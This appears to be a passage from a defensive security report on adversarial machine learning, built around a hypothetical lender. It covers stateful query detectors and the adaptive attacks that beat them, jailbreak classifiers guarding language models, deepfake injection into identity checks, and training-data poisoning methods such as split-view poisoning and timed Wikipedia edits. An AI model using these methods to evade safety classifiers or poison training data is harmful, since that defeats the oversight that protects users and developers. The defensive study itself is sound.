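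The theorem also assumes that the attacker's changes stay within a set distance of the original input and that the detector uses only the input it is given. Tramèr notes that it doesn't cover stickers placed on an object, because their size isn't a distance in the required sense. It also doesn't cover a fraudster who invents an entire loan application. Nor does it apply to a lender that checks the stated salary against a payroll provider's records, because no detector could get that information from the application alone.

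### Flagging an attack or answering it correctly

In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) ask whether a defender who can't recognise an attack could still respond to it correctly. In their setup, the defender trains a model f and gives it to the attacker, who sends back a batch of inputs x̂. The defender then responds, and how it responds determines the kind of defence.

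In defence by detection, the response is a single bit b, where b = 1 means that the batch is suspicious. In defence by mitigation, the defender returns b together with its own answers y, which may differ from the model's. Both must meet two conditions on ordinary inputs: the model rarely makes mistakes, and the defender rarely flags them. The third condition, soundness, must hold against every attacker with limited computing power. For detection it is

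Pr[err(x̂, f(x̂)) ≤ ε or b = 1] ≥ 1 − δ,

and for mitigation it is

Pr[err(x̂, y) ≤ ε or b = 1] ≥ 1 − δ.

The function err gives the share of wrong answers, and ε and δ are small. A detector must flag the batch whenever the model would get too much of it wrong. A mitigator may instead supply better answers.

Gluch and Goldwasser show that, for classification, a detector can be converted into a mitigator and vice versa. A detector becomes a mitigator if the defender returns the model's own answers along with the flag. For the reverse, the defender compares the mitigator's answers with the model's and raises the flag when too many differ. This works because each input has only one correct label, so when two answers differ, at least one must be wrong. Unlike Tramèr's construction, these conversions add little computation and don't require a limit on how far the attacker may alter an input.

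The comparison fails when a question has many good answers, as most questions to a language model do. Two good summaries of the same article will differ, so a detector that flagged every difference would flag almost every input. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a generative task for which mitigation is possible but detection is not, assuming certain cryptographic tools exist.

Every problem in the task has a level of difficulty, and a correct answer to a problem at level k is itself a problem at level k + √k or higher. A model trained on K samples can solve problems only up to about level K. The attacker feeds the model's answers back to it until one of them is a problem the model can't solve. Encryption hides that problem's level from the defender, so a detector can't tell it apart from any other encrypted problem. Mitigation doesn't require knowing the level. The mitigator draws roughly √K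 more samples, or about a thousand for a model trained on a million, and can then advance one more step from any problem the attacker could have reached.

This task wouldn't arise outside a proof, but it shows that a system that can't detect attacks can sometimes still withstand them. It is little guide to whether extra computing helps in practice, where the evidence is mixed. Gluch and Goldwasser cite a 2022 evaluation in which image defences that did extra work on each input were no more robust than ordinary ones, though all of them needed more computation. They also cite a 2025 study in which giving reasoning models more time to think made them more robust to many attacks, with some exceptions.

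### Comparing each query with earlier ones

Trial-and-error attacks such as Square Attack send long runs of nearly identical queries, which most customers have no reason to send. Stateful detection looks for such runs. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) divides a typical system into four parts: a method of condensing each query, a store of earlier queries, a similarity threshold, and a response, such as rejecting the query or banning the account. Designs differ mainly in how they condense the queries.

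Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, built one of the first such systems, for a service that labels images and returns only the label:

1. A neural network condenses each image into 256 numbers. Its designers trained it to give similar numbers to copies of a picture that someone has rotated, shifted or brightened.
2. The service stores these numbers for each user for a limited time.
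3. When a new image arrives, the service finds the 50 most similar images in that user's history and averages their distances from the new one.
4. If the average falls below a threshold, the service flags the query, clears the history and closes the account. It can close the account after a random delay, so that the attacker can't tell which query triggered the alarm.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on CIFAR-10 with two standard attacks. One needed about 325,200 queries on average to produce a single adversarial image and triggered 6,377 alarms. The other needed about 14,720 queries and triggered 288 alarms. Both attacks still succeeded every time, but each alarm would lead to a ban, and the attacker would then need a new account. At $10 per account, the second attack would cost about $2,900.

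Those averages work out to one alarm every 51 queries. That is almost the highest rate the design allows, because the system needs 50 earlier queries to compare before it can raise an alarm. This limit also means that an attacker spends less when an attack needs fewer queries. An attack that needed only 200, as some methods do when the service reveals its scores, could trigger no more than three or four alarms, and the attacker would spend about $40 on accounts.

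False alarms are a bigger problem when the penalty is a ban. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary images would trigger an alarm. If alarms came independently at that rate, a customer who sent 1,000 ordinary images would have a 63% chance of losing the account. The real chance depends on the images: a varied collection of photographs might never trigger an alarm, while a shop's photographs of the same shoe from 60 angles probably would. Chen and colleagues accept that a working service may need a lower false-alarm rate.

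### Matching fingerprints across accounts

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) is designed to catch attackers who spread their queries over many accounts. This requires comparing each query with all users' earlier queries, which is slow if the service compares whole images. Comparing one image with a million others took 23 minutes on an ordinary six-core server.

Blacklight condenses each image into a fingerprint. It first rounds the colour values, which removes very small changes, and then hashes every run of 20 consecutive values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, which give 3,053 hashes, and Blacklight keeps 50 of them. It flags a new image if more than a set number of its 50 hashes match those of any stored image.

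Small changes barely affect the fingerprint. Altering ten widely separated values changes at most 200 of the 3,053 windows, or about 6.6%, so about 47 of the 50 hashes should still match. Unrelated photographs share very few hashes. The service also mixes a secret value into the hashes, so an attacker can't predict which parts of the image the fingerprint will depend on.

Li and colleagues tried five attacks on four image-recognition tasks. Blacklight detected every attack before it succeeded, usually within two to six queries, although one method took up to about 40 on average. They rejected the flagged queries but left the accounts open, so an honest customer loses only one answer to a false alarm. Switching accounts doesn't help an attacker, because the next near-copy will still match the shared store. With flagged queries rejected, no attack succeeded within the 100,000-query limit.

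The store can't grow forever, so Li and colleagues suggest emptying it every day or two. An attacker could then send a few queries, wait for the store to be emptied, and continue. That would make the attack much slower, but a fraudster with several months to spare might accept the delay.

Neither system protects against someone who prepares the attack on a surrogate or a stolen copy of the model and then sends only the finished input. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest combining stateful detection with a form of adversarial training, which hardens the model itself.

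### How stateful detectors fare against adaptive attackers

The first tests were encouraging. Chen and colleagues attacked their own detector by disguising each query, for example by changing the brightness of the image, hoping to avoid a match in the detector while still getting the same answer from the model. Some disguises made the attack fail. Disguising queries in the slower attack reduced the number of alarms, but every version they tried still triggered at least 100 on average. Li and colleagues reported similar resilience for Blacklight, including against a simulated attacker who could estimate gradients perfectly.

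Feng, Hooda and colleagues later adapted six common attacks to several stateful defences in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks* (2023). This raised the attacks' success rates from almost 0% to almost 100% on multiple datasets, with a reasonable number of queries. The earlier tests had also used adaptive attackers, so the defenders had apparently underestimated what an attacker could do with the same information.

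*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) attributes the weakness to the way most of these systems compare a new query with each earlier one separately. An attacker can keep every pair just different enough to stay under the similarity threshold. Honest queries can also resemble each other by chance and trigger false alarms, so lowering the threshold to catch the attacker will flag more honest customers. The paper proposes examining the pattern across the whole series of related queries.

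Success rates also don't measure how much an attacker risks being caught. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr, 2023) points out that many models are used to detect bad material, such as malware. A query flagged as bad may get the sender suspended, while one that passes as harmless carries almost no risk. Standard attacks send many queries that get flagged. The paper's modified attacks sent between 1.5 and 7.3 times fewer of these, but often needed far more queries in total.

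Invented prices show how this changes the ranking. Suppose an ordinary query costs a cent and a flagged one costs a $10 account. An attack with 1,000 queries, of which 500 are flagged, costs about $5,000. An attack with 20,000 queries, of which 100 are flagged, costs about $1,200, even though it looks worse by the usual measure because it takes 20 times as many queries. If each account cost $200, as each identity costs the fraud ring, the second attack would cost about $20,000. A stateful detector that attackers can beat may still protect a lender if beating it triggers some alarms and each alarm costs the attacker money.

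The lender would also have to decide what to compare. An applicant who corrects a typing mistake and reapplies sends a near-copy, and so do two colleagues on similar salaries. The ring's applications carry 500 different names and may have little in common on the form. Matches in details that take the ring money or time to vary, such as devices, phone numbers and the accounts that receive the loans, would be more useful.

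### Classifiers before and after a language model

Providers of language models now use detectors against jailbreaks, which are prompts crafted to make a model give answers it should refuse. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), from Anthropic, describes a defense against universal jailbreaks, which are single strategies that work on many forbidden questions. The system uses one classifier to check the model's inputs and another to check its outputs.

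The system relies on a written "constitution" that sets out which kinds of content are harmful and which are acceptable. A developer uses it to generate synthetic examples, then trains an input classifier and an output classifier on these examples and a large pool of harmless material, which keeps false alarms down. The output classifier checks the answer as the model produces it, so the system can stop the answer partway through. This may catch attacks whose prompts are unlike any training example, because the attacker still wants a usable answer, and dangerous instructions are often easier to recognise than the trick that produced them. The input classifier blocks prompts designed to disguise the answer.

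Anthropic tested the classifiers on 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The prompts succeeded 86% of the time against the unguarded model and 4.4% against the guarded one. The guarded system needed 23.7% more computing and refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic, which would be about 3,800 extra refusals a day for a service that handles a million daily requests. If genuine attempts to get dangerous information are as rare as the lender's ten frauds in 100,000, most of the people refused are asking about something innocent.

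*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Perez and Sharma, 2026) describes a successor that judges an answer together with the whole conversation. This addresses a weakness in the first design, in which an answer could look harmless because the classifier read it without the question.

Reading every conversation in full takes a lot of compute, so a lighter classifier screens all the traffic and sends only suspicious exchanges to a more thorough one. If the first check uses one unit of compute, the second uses 100, and 1% of exchanges reach the second, the average is two units per exchange instead of 100. The second classifier can't catch an attack that the first one misses, so the first has to flag exchanges readily, even though this causes many false alarms.

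The successor also uses linear probes, simple classifiers that read the model's internal calculations. They need little extra computation because the model has already done those calculations. A probe leaves the model unchanged, so it still counts as an outside defence, but installing one requires access to the model's internals.

Perez and Sharma report that together these changes let the system run on one-fortieth of the compute used by their classifier that reads every exchange in full. The system refused 0.05% of production traffic. People spent more than 1,700 hours trying to defeat it with a universal jailbreak, but no attack got answers to all eight test questions as detailed as those of an unguarded model.

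That is a demanding standard for the attacker, because an attack that got full answers to seven of the eight questions would count as a failure, even though someone who needed only one of those answers would have got it. The result therefore shows that universal jailbreaks were hard to find, not that each forbidden answer was out of reach. More generally, researchers who designed attacks against particular language-model filters in 2025 and 2026 got past most of the filters they tested.

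There are also theoretical limits on input filters. Gluch and Goldwasser cite a 2025 proof by Ball and colleagues that some harmful prompts can look the same as innocent ones to any efficient filter. Checking the output avoids this limit only if the classifier can recognise a bad answer. It may be able to recognise instructions for making a weapon, but detecting a hidden flaw in a computer program could be as hard as writing a good program.

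### Updating the guard

A separate guard is practical because it can be updated faster than the model it protects. Changing a model can alter its behaviour on every task, so its owner has to test everything again. A guard has only one job and is usually much smaller. When a new threat appears, developers can revise a constitutional classifier's written rules, generate new examples and retrain it without changing the model. If the new version blocks too many honest users, they can restore the old one the same day.

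Suppose a new kind of forgery starts costing the lender $50,000 a day, in ten loans of $5,000 each. Retraining, validating and approving a new credit model takes six weeks, while a new detection rule takes two days. If the rule stops the forgery, it saves 40 days of losses, or $2 million. Even a rule that fraudsters learn to evade after two weeks would save about $700,000, and the lender could use the time to work on a more lasting defence.

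A quick update has its own risks. Somebody first has to notice the attack, and a detector trained on earlier attacks may not help. The new rule also needs testing on honest applications, because a mistake affects everyone at once. A rule that raised the false alarm rate from 1% to 2% would flag another 990 honest applicants every month. Probes that use a model's internal calculations have to be retrained whenever the model changes, so a provider that relies on them can't update its model and its guard entirely separately.

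## Can the inputs themselves be made harder to fake?

Besides trying to detect malicious inputs, a defender can limit what an attacker is able to send, for example by accepting only pictures that come live from a camera. Suppose the lender asks each applicant for a selfie to compare with the photograph on an identity document. A fraudster who can upload a file can set every pixel to any value. Requiring a live picture from a phone's camera means the fraudster must put something convincing in front of the lens or find a way to bypass the camera.

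### From an uploaded file to a physical object

Evtimov and colleagues recommend choosing inputs that take more work to fake. Their comparison of attacks on computer vision also suggests what a defender could check in each case.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the defender could check |
|---|---|---|
| Upload a chosen file | Ordinary software | Whether the file is well formed |
| Print a patch or sticker | Expertise and knowledge of the model's internals | Whether the model's answer changes with the angle |
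| Project a false object | A particular set-up or expensive equipment | Whether another sensor finds anything solid there |
| Fool a depth sensor | An odd-looking object that is hard to make | Whether it looks wrong to a camera or a person |
| Fool a camera and a depth sensor at once | An object that deceives both | Whether it agrees with a map or other record |

Evtimov and colleagues expect that combining different kinds of sensor would increase the attacker's effort, but they didn't measure by how much.

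Some physical attacks are cheap. Anyone can hold up a phone that shows the victim's photograph. Specialists call this a presentation attack, because the camera is real and only the image or object in front of it is fake. Requiring a live camera therefore achieves little unless the lender also checks for screens, printouts and masks.

### Getting around the camera

According to *Injection attack* (Carta, 2025), good systems now detect screens easily, so attackers have an incentive to bypass the camera. In an injection attack, they feed pictures directly into the software. The simplest tool is a virtual camera, a program that the computer treats as a real camera. It gives the fraudster back almost all the freedom they would have if they could upload a file. Attackers can also imitate a phone on a computer, rewrite the part of an app that reads the camera, or replace the pictures on their way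 to the server.

A defender can look for traces of this outside the image. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) describes a system that uses no visual cues. Haider, in *Your liveness check passed. Was there ever a camera?*, notes that a phone app can usually check more about the device than a web page can. FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime unit, lists the use of a third-party webcam plugin during live verification as a warning sign, but says a single sign isn't proof. Many honest people install such software to blur their background in video calls.

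Device attestation provides stronger evidence. A typical scheme works like this:

1. The phone's maker puts a secret key in a protected chip and vouches for the matching public key.
2. The lender's server sends the phone a random number that expires after a minute.
3. The chip signs a statement containing that number, the identity of the app and the condition of the phone's software.
4. The server checks the signature, and refuses the selfie if the statement is missing, out of date or reports modified software.

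The random number prevents a fraudster from reusing an old statement. In signed capture, the device also signs the picture:

σ = Sign_k(H(image) ‖ r).

Here k is the secret key, H(image) is a digital fingerprint of the picture, r is the server's random number and ‖ joins H(image) and r. Changing one pixel changes the fingerprint, so the signature no longer matches. If the key is safe and the device signs only what its own camera records, the lender knows that the picture is fresh and unaltered. But the lender doesn't know whether the camera was pointed at a real scene or a very good screen.

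Attestation also turns away honest people who have old phones or apply from a computer. A flaw in one popular phone could let attackers sign whatever they like until the maker revokes the affected keys. Accepting only devices a customer has already registered helps with later logins, but a new applicant has no registered device, and a fraudster can register their own.

### Asking for something unpredictable

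A liveness check tests whether a living person is in front of the camera. Passive checks only analyse the picture. Active checks require an action, such as turning the head. Choosing the action at random defeats a video prepared in advance, but not a live face swap, in which software replaces the fraudster's face with the victim's and copies each movement as it happens. The action is still useful if it causes visible errors in the swap.

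Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, tested which gestures make face swaps easier to detect. Six volunteers recorded 36 genuine sessions and 72 attacks, in which one of two face-swap programs fed its output through a virtual camera. In each session, the volunteer held still for two seconds, then performed five to nine gestures in random order. An existing detector that hadn't been trained on either program scored the footage.

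The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen genuine session. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The detector scored 0.878 while people held still and 0.988 when its scores were averaged over the gestures. Some of that improvement may have come from having more footage to analyse.

One gesture, covering part of the face, made swaps by FaceFusion, one of the two programs, harder to detect. The AUC was 0.910 when people held still and 0.840 when they covered part of their face. The gesture exposed older face swaps, but FaceFusion has a feature that keeps hands in front of the swapped face. Firc and colleagues didn't repeat the test with the feature switched off, so they can't be sure that it caused the drop. A company that picked this gesture because it worked a few years ago could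 be making its check worse.

The complete system, which combined the scores with a check that people did the gestures in time, missed 2 of the 72 attacks and rejected 4 of the 36 genuine sessions. If the lender had the same error rates, it would turn away about 11,000 of its 99,000 honest applicants each month. The sample is far too small for a reliable forecast, and the attackers used the programs unmodified, without trying to fool the detector.

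A newer challenge shows random shapes on the phone's screen and checks for their reflections in the person's eyes. Stephanie Schuckers of the University of North Carolina at Charlotte described it in a talk reported in Biometric Update's *FIDO testing experts address deepfake threat and biometrics certification changes* (2026). A face swap would have to add the right reflections in the right order as the shapes changed.

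### Government tests and a European standard

The US Department of Homeland Security tested six active and 12 passive commercial systems against presentation attacks, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. Three active systems met the department's minimum standard for stopping attacks, but only one passive system did. That passive system missed 1.7% of attacks and rejected fewer than 0.5% of genuine users. One active system stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of genuine users, just over the 5% limit.

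A system that stops presentation attacks may still be open to injection, which needs its own tests. CEN, a European standards body, published a specification for these tests, CEN/TS 18099, in November 2024. A laboratory first looks for an injection attack that gets through, then tries to reproduce it and rates its severity. The specification's three levels, basic, substantial and high, differ in the number of attacks and days of testing. Carta, who edited the specification, directs CLR Labs, which sells such evaluations. An international standard is due in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099*.

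The published results look excellent. Biometric Update's *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation* reports that a product from Idemia Public Security blocked all 900 attack attempts at the substantial level, including face swaps, replayed recordings and other deepfakes. It wrongly rejected 2 of 300 legitimate transactions. Biometric Update's *Innovatrics biometric IAD certified by CLR Labs for High level protection* reports that another product let no attacks through at the high level and rejected 1.3% of legitimate users.

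These results come from companies that passed and chose to announce it, so they don't show how a typical product performs. They also cover only the attacks that the laboratories tried. And a product can pass while rejecting many more honest users than these two did. iProov (2026), a vendor that has passed the test, says the standard allows a product to reject up to 15% of legitimate users. At the lender, 15% would be 14,850 honest people a month.

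The Department of Homeland Security is adding deepfakes to its 2026 tests. Biometric Update's *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* says the department hasn't published the test protocol, so it isn't clear whether injection will have its own test.

### Fooling a voice login

The voice-recognition attack that Raff and colleagues reviewed shows how several input checks work together. Some banking and payment apps send the user a random phrase to read aloud. *Attack on practical speaker verification system using universal adversarial perturbations* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) studies a design in which the recording must then pass three checks: one for signs that it came from a loudspeaker, one that the voice matches the customer's, and one that the words are right.

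The voice check uses a neural network F to turn each recording into a list of numbers. It accepts the speaker if the similarity s between the new list and the customer's stored one reaches a threshold θ. The attacker speaks the phrase, x, in their own voice while a laptop beside them plays a crafted sound, δ. Writing y for the customer's recording, the attacker wants

s(F(x + δ), F(y)) ≥ θ

for any phrase x. Zhang and colleagues started from 15 recordings of the attacker saying different things and adjusted δ until it worked on all of them. They then made the sound less intrusive, so that speech-recognition software could still understand the words. They also measured the room's echoes and allowed for them in the calculation.

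The random phrase stops someone from playing an old recording of the customer, but it doesn't stop this attack, because the same sound works with any phrase.

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack on three volunteers in a meeting room, with the microphone 1.7 metres from the speaker. When two men took turns impersonating each other, the voice check accepted the impostor every time. Random noise with the same peak level never worked. The speech recogniser got 15% of the words wrong with the attack sound, compared with 11% without it. A bank could hardly reject recordings on that basis, because a check that strict would also reject many honest customers.

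That 100% success rate is for the voice check alone. Only 67.7% of 120 attack recordings passed the loudspeaker check, compared with 37.7% for earlier attacks, which played the whole voice through a loudspeaker. If each attempt had an independent 67.7% chance of passing, an attacker with three attempts would get through the loudspeaker check about 97% of the time.

Raff and colleagues object that the attack needs a known room and a set distance. This matters if the microphone belongs to the bank, for example in a branch, but someone logging in remotely can choose the room, measure its echoes and put the phone wherever they like. Getting the voice model itself is a bigger obstacle, since Zhang and colleagues had full knowledge of it. They also needed a recording of the customer.

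Raff and colleagues' suggestion to accept logins only from registered devices is more convincing, because the attacker would then need the customer's phone as well as the crafted sound. A key stored in the phone's chip would be safer than a phone number, because criminals sometimes persuade phone companies to move a victim's number to another SIM card. The bank would also have to make sure that the sound came through the phone's microphone. When Zhang and colleagues tested adding the sound digitally, with no loudspeaker or room involved, it worked more than 96% of the time.

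### Sensors that have to agree

A self-driving car can compare its camera images with readings from lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. An image projected onto the road may look like a pedestrian on camera, but the lidar will measure only flat road.

How much this helps depends on how the car combines the two. Suppose an attacker can fool each sensor 30% of the time, and the sensors fail independently. These are the attacker's chances of success under two simple rules:

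| Rule | Hiding a real obstacle | Inventing a false one |
|---|---|---|
| Brake if either sensor reports an obstacle | 9% | 51% |
| Brake only if both sensors report one | 51% | 9% |

Each rule makes one attack harder and the other easier. A manufacturer would probably rather have a vehicle brake needlessly than hit someone, but an attacker can use that braking to cause a rear-end collision.

The assumption that sensors fail independently is also doubtful. The probability of fooling both a camera and a lidar is the probability of fooling the camera multiplied by the probability of fooling the lidar *given that the camera is already fooled*. An attacker who designs one object to fool both sensors can make that second probability very high. In 2021, Yulong Cao and colleagues designed 3D-printable objects whose shape hid them from the camera and the lidar at the same time. The attack succeeded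 more than 90% of the time against the fusion methods in open-source driving software.

A phone in someone's hand moves slightly while it takes a selfie. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) proposes using the phone's motion sensors to check for this movement. A phone simulated on a desktop computer may report no movement, and a phone mounted in front of a screen may be unusually still. An attacker who controls the software could send invented motion data, but it would have to match the video from moment to moment if the lender compared the two.

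Firc and colleagues found that timing can help detect attacks when the image is weak evidence. Attack sessions typically took about a second longer to satisfy the system, since the software had to create each swapped frame and pass it through the virtual camera. The delay distinguished attacks best when people covered part of their face, giving an AUC of 0.800 on its own. The same gesture made FaceFusion harder to detect from the image. A faster computer might shrink the delay, and an honest applicant with a slow connection could look like an attacker, so each company would have to set its own threshold.

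### Consistency from frame to frame

Evtimov and colleagues noticed that physical attacks on video brought the model's answer close to what the attacker wanted in some frames but had no effect in others. A sticker that works from one angle and distance may not work from another. They suggest treating this inconsistency between frames as a possible sign of an attack, but give no figures for how often it occurs.

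Suppose a sticker fools a car's model in 70% of frames, and the car acts only on an answer that holds for ten frames in a row. If the frames were independent, the false answer would last that long only about 3% of the time. But a camera that takes 30 frames a second sees almost the same view in each, so the frames are far from independent, and a sticker that works once will probably work several times in a row. Waiting for ten frames also delays the car's response by a third of a second, during which it travels about ten metres at motorway speed.

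Scenes that no one has tampered with can flicker too, for example when a lorry briefly hides a road sign. Attackers can also design a sticker to have a stable effect by testing it at many angles and distances before printing it, much as Zhang and colleagues allowed for room echoes.

A face swap must work throughout a conversation, and a single glitch can expose it. According to Biometric Update's *AI fraud pushes identity defenses toward IAD and continuous verification* (2026), a lag during a live video check in Spain revealed the real face of a man who was using one. Police accuse him of posing as 30 people in 38 attempts to obtain digital signatures. Defenders should not rely on such glitches, since he had apparently made many attempts before this one exposed him.

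### What counts as a valid input?

Ordinary software routinely rejects invalid inputs before processing them. Evtimov and colleagues would like machine-learning systems to do the same, but for many of these systems nobody can say exactly what a valid input is.

Some parts of an input can be defined exactly. The lender can require a real calendar date for the date of birth, a loan term that it offers and a salary in whole thousands. These rules limit what an attacker can do. For example, someone looking for the lowest salary that the model accepts can find it only to the nearest thousand. But a false salary of $80,000 passes these rules just as a true one does.

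File formats have exact rules too, and attackers can hide things in whatever the rules permit. A mail system could remove the PDF comments used in the Gmail experiment before the model reads the file. This doesn't work well for photographs, because nobody can list which pixels are safe to discard.

Signed capture also gives an exact test, but only of where a picture came from and whether anyone has altered it. Testing whether a road sign is real is harder. Evtimov and colleagues say that a self-driving car shouldn't treat a printed, painted or projected picture of a sign as real, but a genuine stop sign is also a printed object on a pole, and a good copy may look identical. The important difference is whether the highway authority put the sign there, which a camera can't detect. The car could check an official map, but the map might not include a temporary sign that road workers put up that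 morning.

When no exact rule exists, developers often train a model to recognise invalid inputs. Evtimov and colleagues object that this second model is likely to have the same weaknesses as the one it protects, and may have less data to learn from. For example, they cite a collection of 18,000 recordings for detecting fake speech, compared with one of more than 65,000 for recognising spoken words. Large image collections don't label printed or projected objects separately from real ones, so a model that learns from them isn't trained to tell the two apart. More data would help, but wouldn't stop an attacker from searching for an input that fools both models, as Carlini and Wagner did with image detectors.

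A modern passport has a chip with data signed by the issuing country, so a lender that reads the chip can verify the signature exactly. A photograph of a document has no such signature, so software has to judge whether the document looks genuine. The Department of Homeland Security tested seven such systems on documents from Maryland and California. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that only one met the target for rejecting fakes, and a different one met the target for accepting genuine documents.

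## How can the handling of training data prevent poisoning?

Training data is rarely digitally signed, so an attacker who can't fool the current model may be able to corrupt the examples used to train the next one. A company can make this harder by controlling where its data comes from, who can change it, and when a newly trained model goes into use.

An attacker can step in at five points between the source of the data and the trained model.

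| Stage | What an attacker can do | What the company can do | What may still get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before collection | Publish misleading pages, or take out loans just to repay them | Choose its sources, and record where each item came from | Bad material from a trusted source |
| Between listing and download | Take over a listed web address and change what it returns | Compare each file with a hash from the time of listing | Files that were bad from the start |
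| Labelling | Get a job as a labeller, or bribe one | Give each item to several people | Correctly labelled items that contain a trigger |
| Storage | Edit records or labels | Sign each record together with its label | Anything that was bad before signing |
| Live feedback | Send messages that the model will learn from | Hold new data back, and approve each new model | Changes that no test reveals |

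### Signing each record with its label

Raff and colleagues recommend a digital signature on every pair of data and label. For the lender, the data x is a loan application and the label y is "repaid" or "defaulted". In the notation used for signed pictures, the signature is

σ = Sign_k(H(x ‖ y)).

It could work like this:

1. When a loan closes, the accounts system joins the application to its outcome and calculates the hash of the two together.
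2. A separate signing service, which alone holds the key, signs the hash.
3. The database stores the application, the outcome and the signature.
4. Before each retraining, a program recalculates every hash and checks it against the signature with the matching public key. It leaves out any record that fails and alerts someone.

The lender hashes each application together with its outcome because, if it signed them separately, an attacker could swap the outcomes of two loans and every signature would still be valid.

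Someone who breaks into the database can no longer change a default to a repayment unnoticed. They could still delete records, for example every default by people who named a certain employer, because the signatures on the remaining records would still be valid. To detect deletions, the lender can also sign a complete list of each quarter's hashes. Neither signature helps if the attacker steals the signing key.

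A signature also can't show that a record was honest when the lender signed it. Records of small loans that a fraud ring repays under a fictitious employer's name would pass, because they match what the accounts system received. According to Raff and colleagues, signing still leaves attackers able to alter an item before anyone labels it, corrupt the labelling, or do both. These attacks affect only new data, so the company can still return to an older copy.

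### Several labellers for each item

Repayment records label themselves, but many companies pay people to label photographs or messages. Suppose an attacker controls 5% of the labellers and the company assigns items at random. With one labeller per item, the attacker can mislabel 5% of the items. With three labellers and a majority vote, two of the three must work for the attacker, which happens for about 0.7% of items:

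3(0.05)²(0.95) + (0.05)³ ≈ 0.007.

The vote still leaves about 725 of the attacker's labels in a set of 100,000 items, and it triples the cost of labelling. It also protects much less if the attacker has many accounts. If the attacker controls 30% of the labeller accounts, the vote cuts the attacker's share of the final labels only to about 22%, so a company that hires labellers online also needs to check who they are. Adding honest labellers doesn't help if the label is correct and the harm lies in a trigger that the attacker has hidden in the item.

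### Web addresses that change hands

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, because storing billions of pictures is expensive and raises copyright and privacy problems. Each user downloads the pictures separately, sometimes years after the list was compiled. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed how an attacker can exploit this delay. When a website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the listed addresses. They call this split-view poisoning, because the person who compiled the list and the person who downloads the pictures see different things.

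With this attack, Carlini and colleagues could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60 a year. Older datasets were generally more vulnerable, but COYO-700M was vulnerable on the day it was released because some domains had expired during the nearly one year it took to compile.

To find out whether people still downloaded these lists, the researchers bought six expired domains for each of ten datasets and logged the requests, without serving any images. Over six months they counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. They then replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model gave a chosen image the label they wanted in 60% of cases, without their changing any captions. They also searched two of the datasets for signs of an earlier attack of this kind and found none.

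Carlini and colleagues propose publishing a hash of every picture along with its address. The downloading program calculates the hash of what it receives and discards anything that doesn't match. Six datasets, including LAION-400M, added hashes after the researchers contacted the maintainers. They also added an optional check to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests to the researchers' domains.

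Published hashes help only if users check them. Two older collections of faces had hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each collection, only one checked them. Three large datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes.

Hash checks also reject pictures that have changed harmlessly. Of the 3.3 million pictures in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Websites often resize or re-encode their pictures, so a user who required a match would lose 62% of what was still available. A perceptual hash, which stays the same when a picture changes slightly, would keep more of them, but an attacker can craft a poisoned picture that matches it. Distributing the pictures themselves is the dependable alternative, but it brings the storage and legal problems that the lists avoid.

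### Edits timed to a snapshot

Wikipedia asks developers not to crawl its live pages and offers regular snapshots instead. Editors usually undo vandalism quickly, but if a snapshot is taken first, the vandalism stays in that copy permanently. Carlini and colleagues use the term "frontrunning" for timing an edit to exploit this. At the time of their study, the snapshot program went through the articles in a fixed order at a steady speed, so they could usually predict when it would reach a given article to within about half an hour. Without making any edits, they estimated that an attacker could get malicious text into 6.5% of English articles. This estimate ignores bans and limits on editing, which would reduce the number considerably.

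One proposed change to the timing of a snapshot is to copy the articles in random order over a full day. If editors take Δ hours to undo a bad edit and the snapshot takes T hours, the probability that the edit is copied is about Δ/T. With the proposal's figures of 2.5 hours for Δ and 24 hours for T, that is about 10%. But an attacker can raise this probability by restoring the edit from new accounts.

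The other measure is to delay the snapshot's release and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Carlini and colleagues estimate that editors would undo 50% of bad edits during a five-minute wait and 90% during a one-day wait. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness, but the paper doesn't report any change to the snapshots. Both measures depend on somebody noticing the edit, and a subtle falsehood in a little-read article may last for years.

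### Delays, archives and rollback

The lender could delay its data in a similar way by keeping new loans out of the training set for six months. If the ring used stolen identities, some victims would find the loans on their credit files and complain, and the lender could remove those records before training the model on them. The delay wouldn't expose a ring that paid real people to borrow. It would also make the model slower to learn about genuine changes, such as a rise in unemployment.

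When poisoned data gets in, the lender needs a clean copy to restore. Raff and colleagues suggest keeping an archive of trusted, labelled data on storage with no network connection, separate from the copy in daily use. Deciding how far back to go is hard. If the lender discovers in October that the ring started in February, restoring January's data also discards nine months of honest loans. With a record of where each item came from, known as provenance, the lender could instead remove only the loans that came through one broker or from the same few devices.

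The lender then has to retrain from scratch, because further training of the poisoned model may leave some of the damage in place. This might take hours for a credit model but months of expensive training for a large language model, whose developer therefore has much more reason to check the data beforehand.

### Approving a new model before release

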